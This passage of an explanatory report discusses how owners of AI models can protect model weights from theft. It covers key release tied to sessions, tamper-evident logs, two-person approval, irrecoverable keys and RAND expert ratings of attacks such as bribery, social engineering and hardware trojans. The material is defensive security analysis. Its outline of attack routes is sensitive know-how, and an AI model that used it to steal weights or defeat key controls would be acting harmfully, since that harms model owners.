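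The server therefore also needs to check facts that a signature can't prove, such as which cable a request came through or whether the machine was due to load the model then. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes this easier because it allows no connections from the secure network to outside networks. If the key server answers only requests from inside, an impostor needs access to the building as well as the stolen identity.

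The owner should also tie each key release to one session, to block the TEE.fail attack's use of borrowed GPU attestation reports. The key server could do this by running a key exchange with the GPU itself, which the GPU would sign. A borrowed report would be useless, because only the real GPU could read the reply. But the GPU would then receive a key to the weights directly, so this works best with narrow keys.

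A limit on the number of key releases achieves little on its own. If a company loads its model 1,000 times a day and the server allows 1,100 releases, a thief who needs only one can easily hide among the rest. With narrow keys, the thief needs 45 releases, each in the name of a particular GPU. The server can refuse to release a second key to the same GPU for the same session. Either the thief's request or the real GPU's request would then fail, giving the owner a reason to investigate.

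Logs help with such investigations if intruders can't alter them. RAND recommends protecting them in hardware, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network. Thiergart and colleagues want a tamper-evident log of attestation checks. Neither kind of log would reveal a trojan that leaks a key after a legitimate release, because the release itself looks normal.

Revoking a compromised identity prevents future key releases but can't recall a key that the thief already has. The thief can also decrypt the weights on private machines without alerting the owner. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undetected for years. An owner who learns of a trojan should therefore assume that the attacker has already read every copy encrypted under the affected keys.

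#### People with access to the keys

Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to approve operations that involve the weights or their keys. They suggest enforcing this cryptographically, by dividing a secret so that neither person knows all of it. Two people can't approve every automatic key release to thousands of accelerators, but they can approve changes to the release rules. That would stop the intruder in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, who used one stolen administrator account to edit the key server's policy.

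The number of authorised people matters as much as the second approval. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of recruiting any one of them, independently of the others:

| People authorised | Attacker needs one | Attacker needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |

For its third security level, RAND suggests that at most 20 people be able to copy the weights. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless very few people, perhaps the low tens, had authorised access, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

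RAND's fifth level goes further with irrecoverable keys, which have no backup, so the data are lost if the owner loses the key. These keys rule out what RAND calls "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations, legal or law-enforcement roles reach all the keys in an emergency. Irrecoverable keys don't affect a trojan in a chip that uses the key, but they let the owner deliberately destroy a key to make every copy encrypted under it useless, including stolen ones, provided the key hasn't already leaked.

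An owner would be unlikely to accept one irrecoverable key for a model that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Three protected devices, each with its own key and its own encrypted copy of the model, would reduce the risk of loss. If each device independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But each additional device is another place for a trojan, and a thief would need only one of the three keys and the matching copy to steal the model.

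### Easier ways to get the same key

All of these measures cost money that the owner could spend on other defences. RAND asked experts to rate 38 attack methods on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. The groups in the table have budgets of up to $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion respectively.

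| Method | Criminal groups and insiders | Leading state programmes | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee or gaining their cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a spy in a job | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Exploiting a software flaw in the access-control system | 2 | 3 | 4 |
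| Stealing a secret that undermines a security protocol | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Planting a backdoor in an access-control algorithm, protocol or product | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last row, by which RAND means flaws that someone deliberately builds into security products, is the closest to a hardware trojan. RAND notes that such backdoors overlap considerably with supply-chain attacks. The experts estimate that even the most capable states would have only a 20% to 40% chance of success with one, compared with more than 80% with a bribe and 60% to 80% with a software flaw of the kind that might expose a key server.

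Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report a similar order. Their experts considered a hardware supply-chain attack substantially harder for the two least capable groups of attackers, since it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. Even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. The experts worried most about spies and informants. These ratings concern research ideas, which employees remember and sometimes mention in conversation. Employees who have never seen a storage key can't reveal it, so human sources are probably less useful for stealing a well-managed key. They could still help copy the encrypted file or place a receiver near a chip.

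RAND's scores are rough. Its experts disagreed most about side channels, supply chains, physical access and human intelligence, the categories that matter here. The scores also assume a weakly defended company. One that requires two approvals, accepts only listed machines and keeps keys inside protected hardware has blocked most of the easier attacks, which makes a trojan relatively more attractive to an attacker, even though it is no easier to build.

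The published guidance is a better record of what experts recommend than of what companies do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already follow the practices at the lower levels of their guidance. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributing does not imply endorsing all of it.

RAND's most direct answer to trojans is to restrict hardware suppliers at the fifth level. The owner should develop hardware itself or buy only from suppliers that a highly reliable source, such as a national security agency, recommends and continues to vet. An owner has little choice of accelerators but much more choice of key servers, network encryptors and small decryption chips. Thiergart and colleagues mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme as a possible source for some components, but private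 companies can use it only when contracting for the government.
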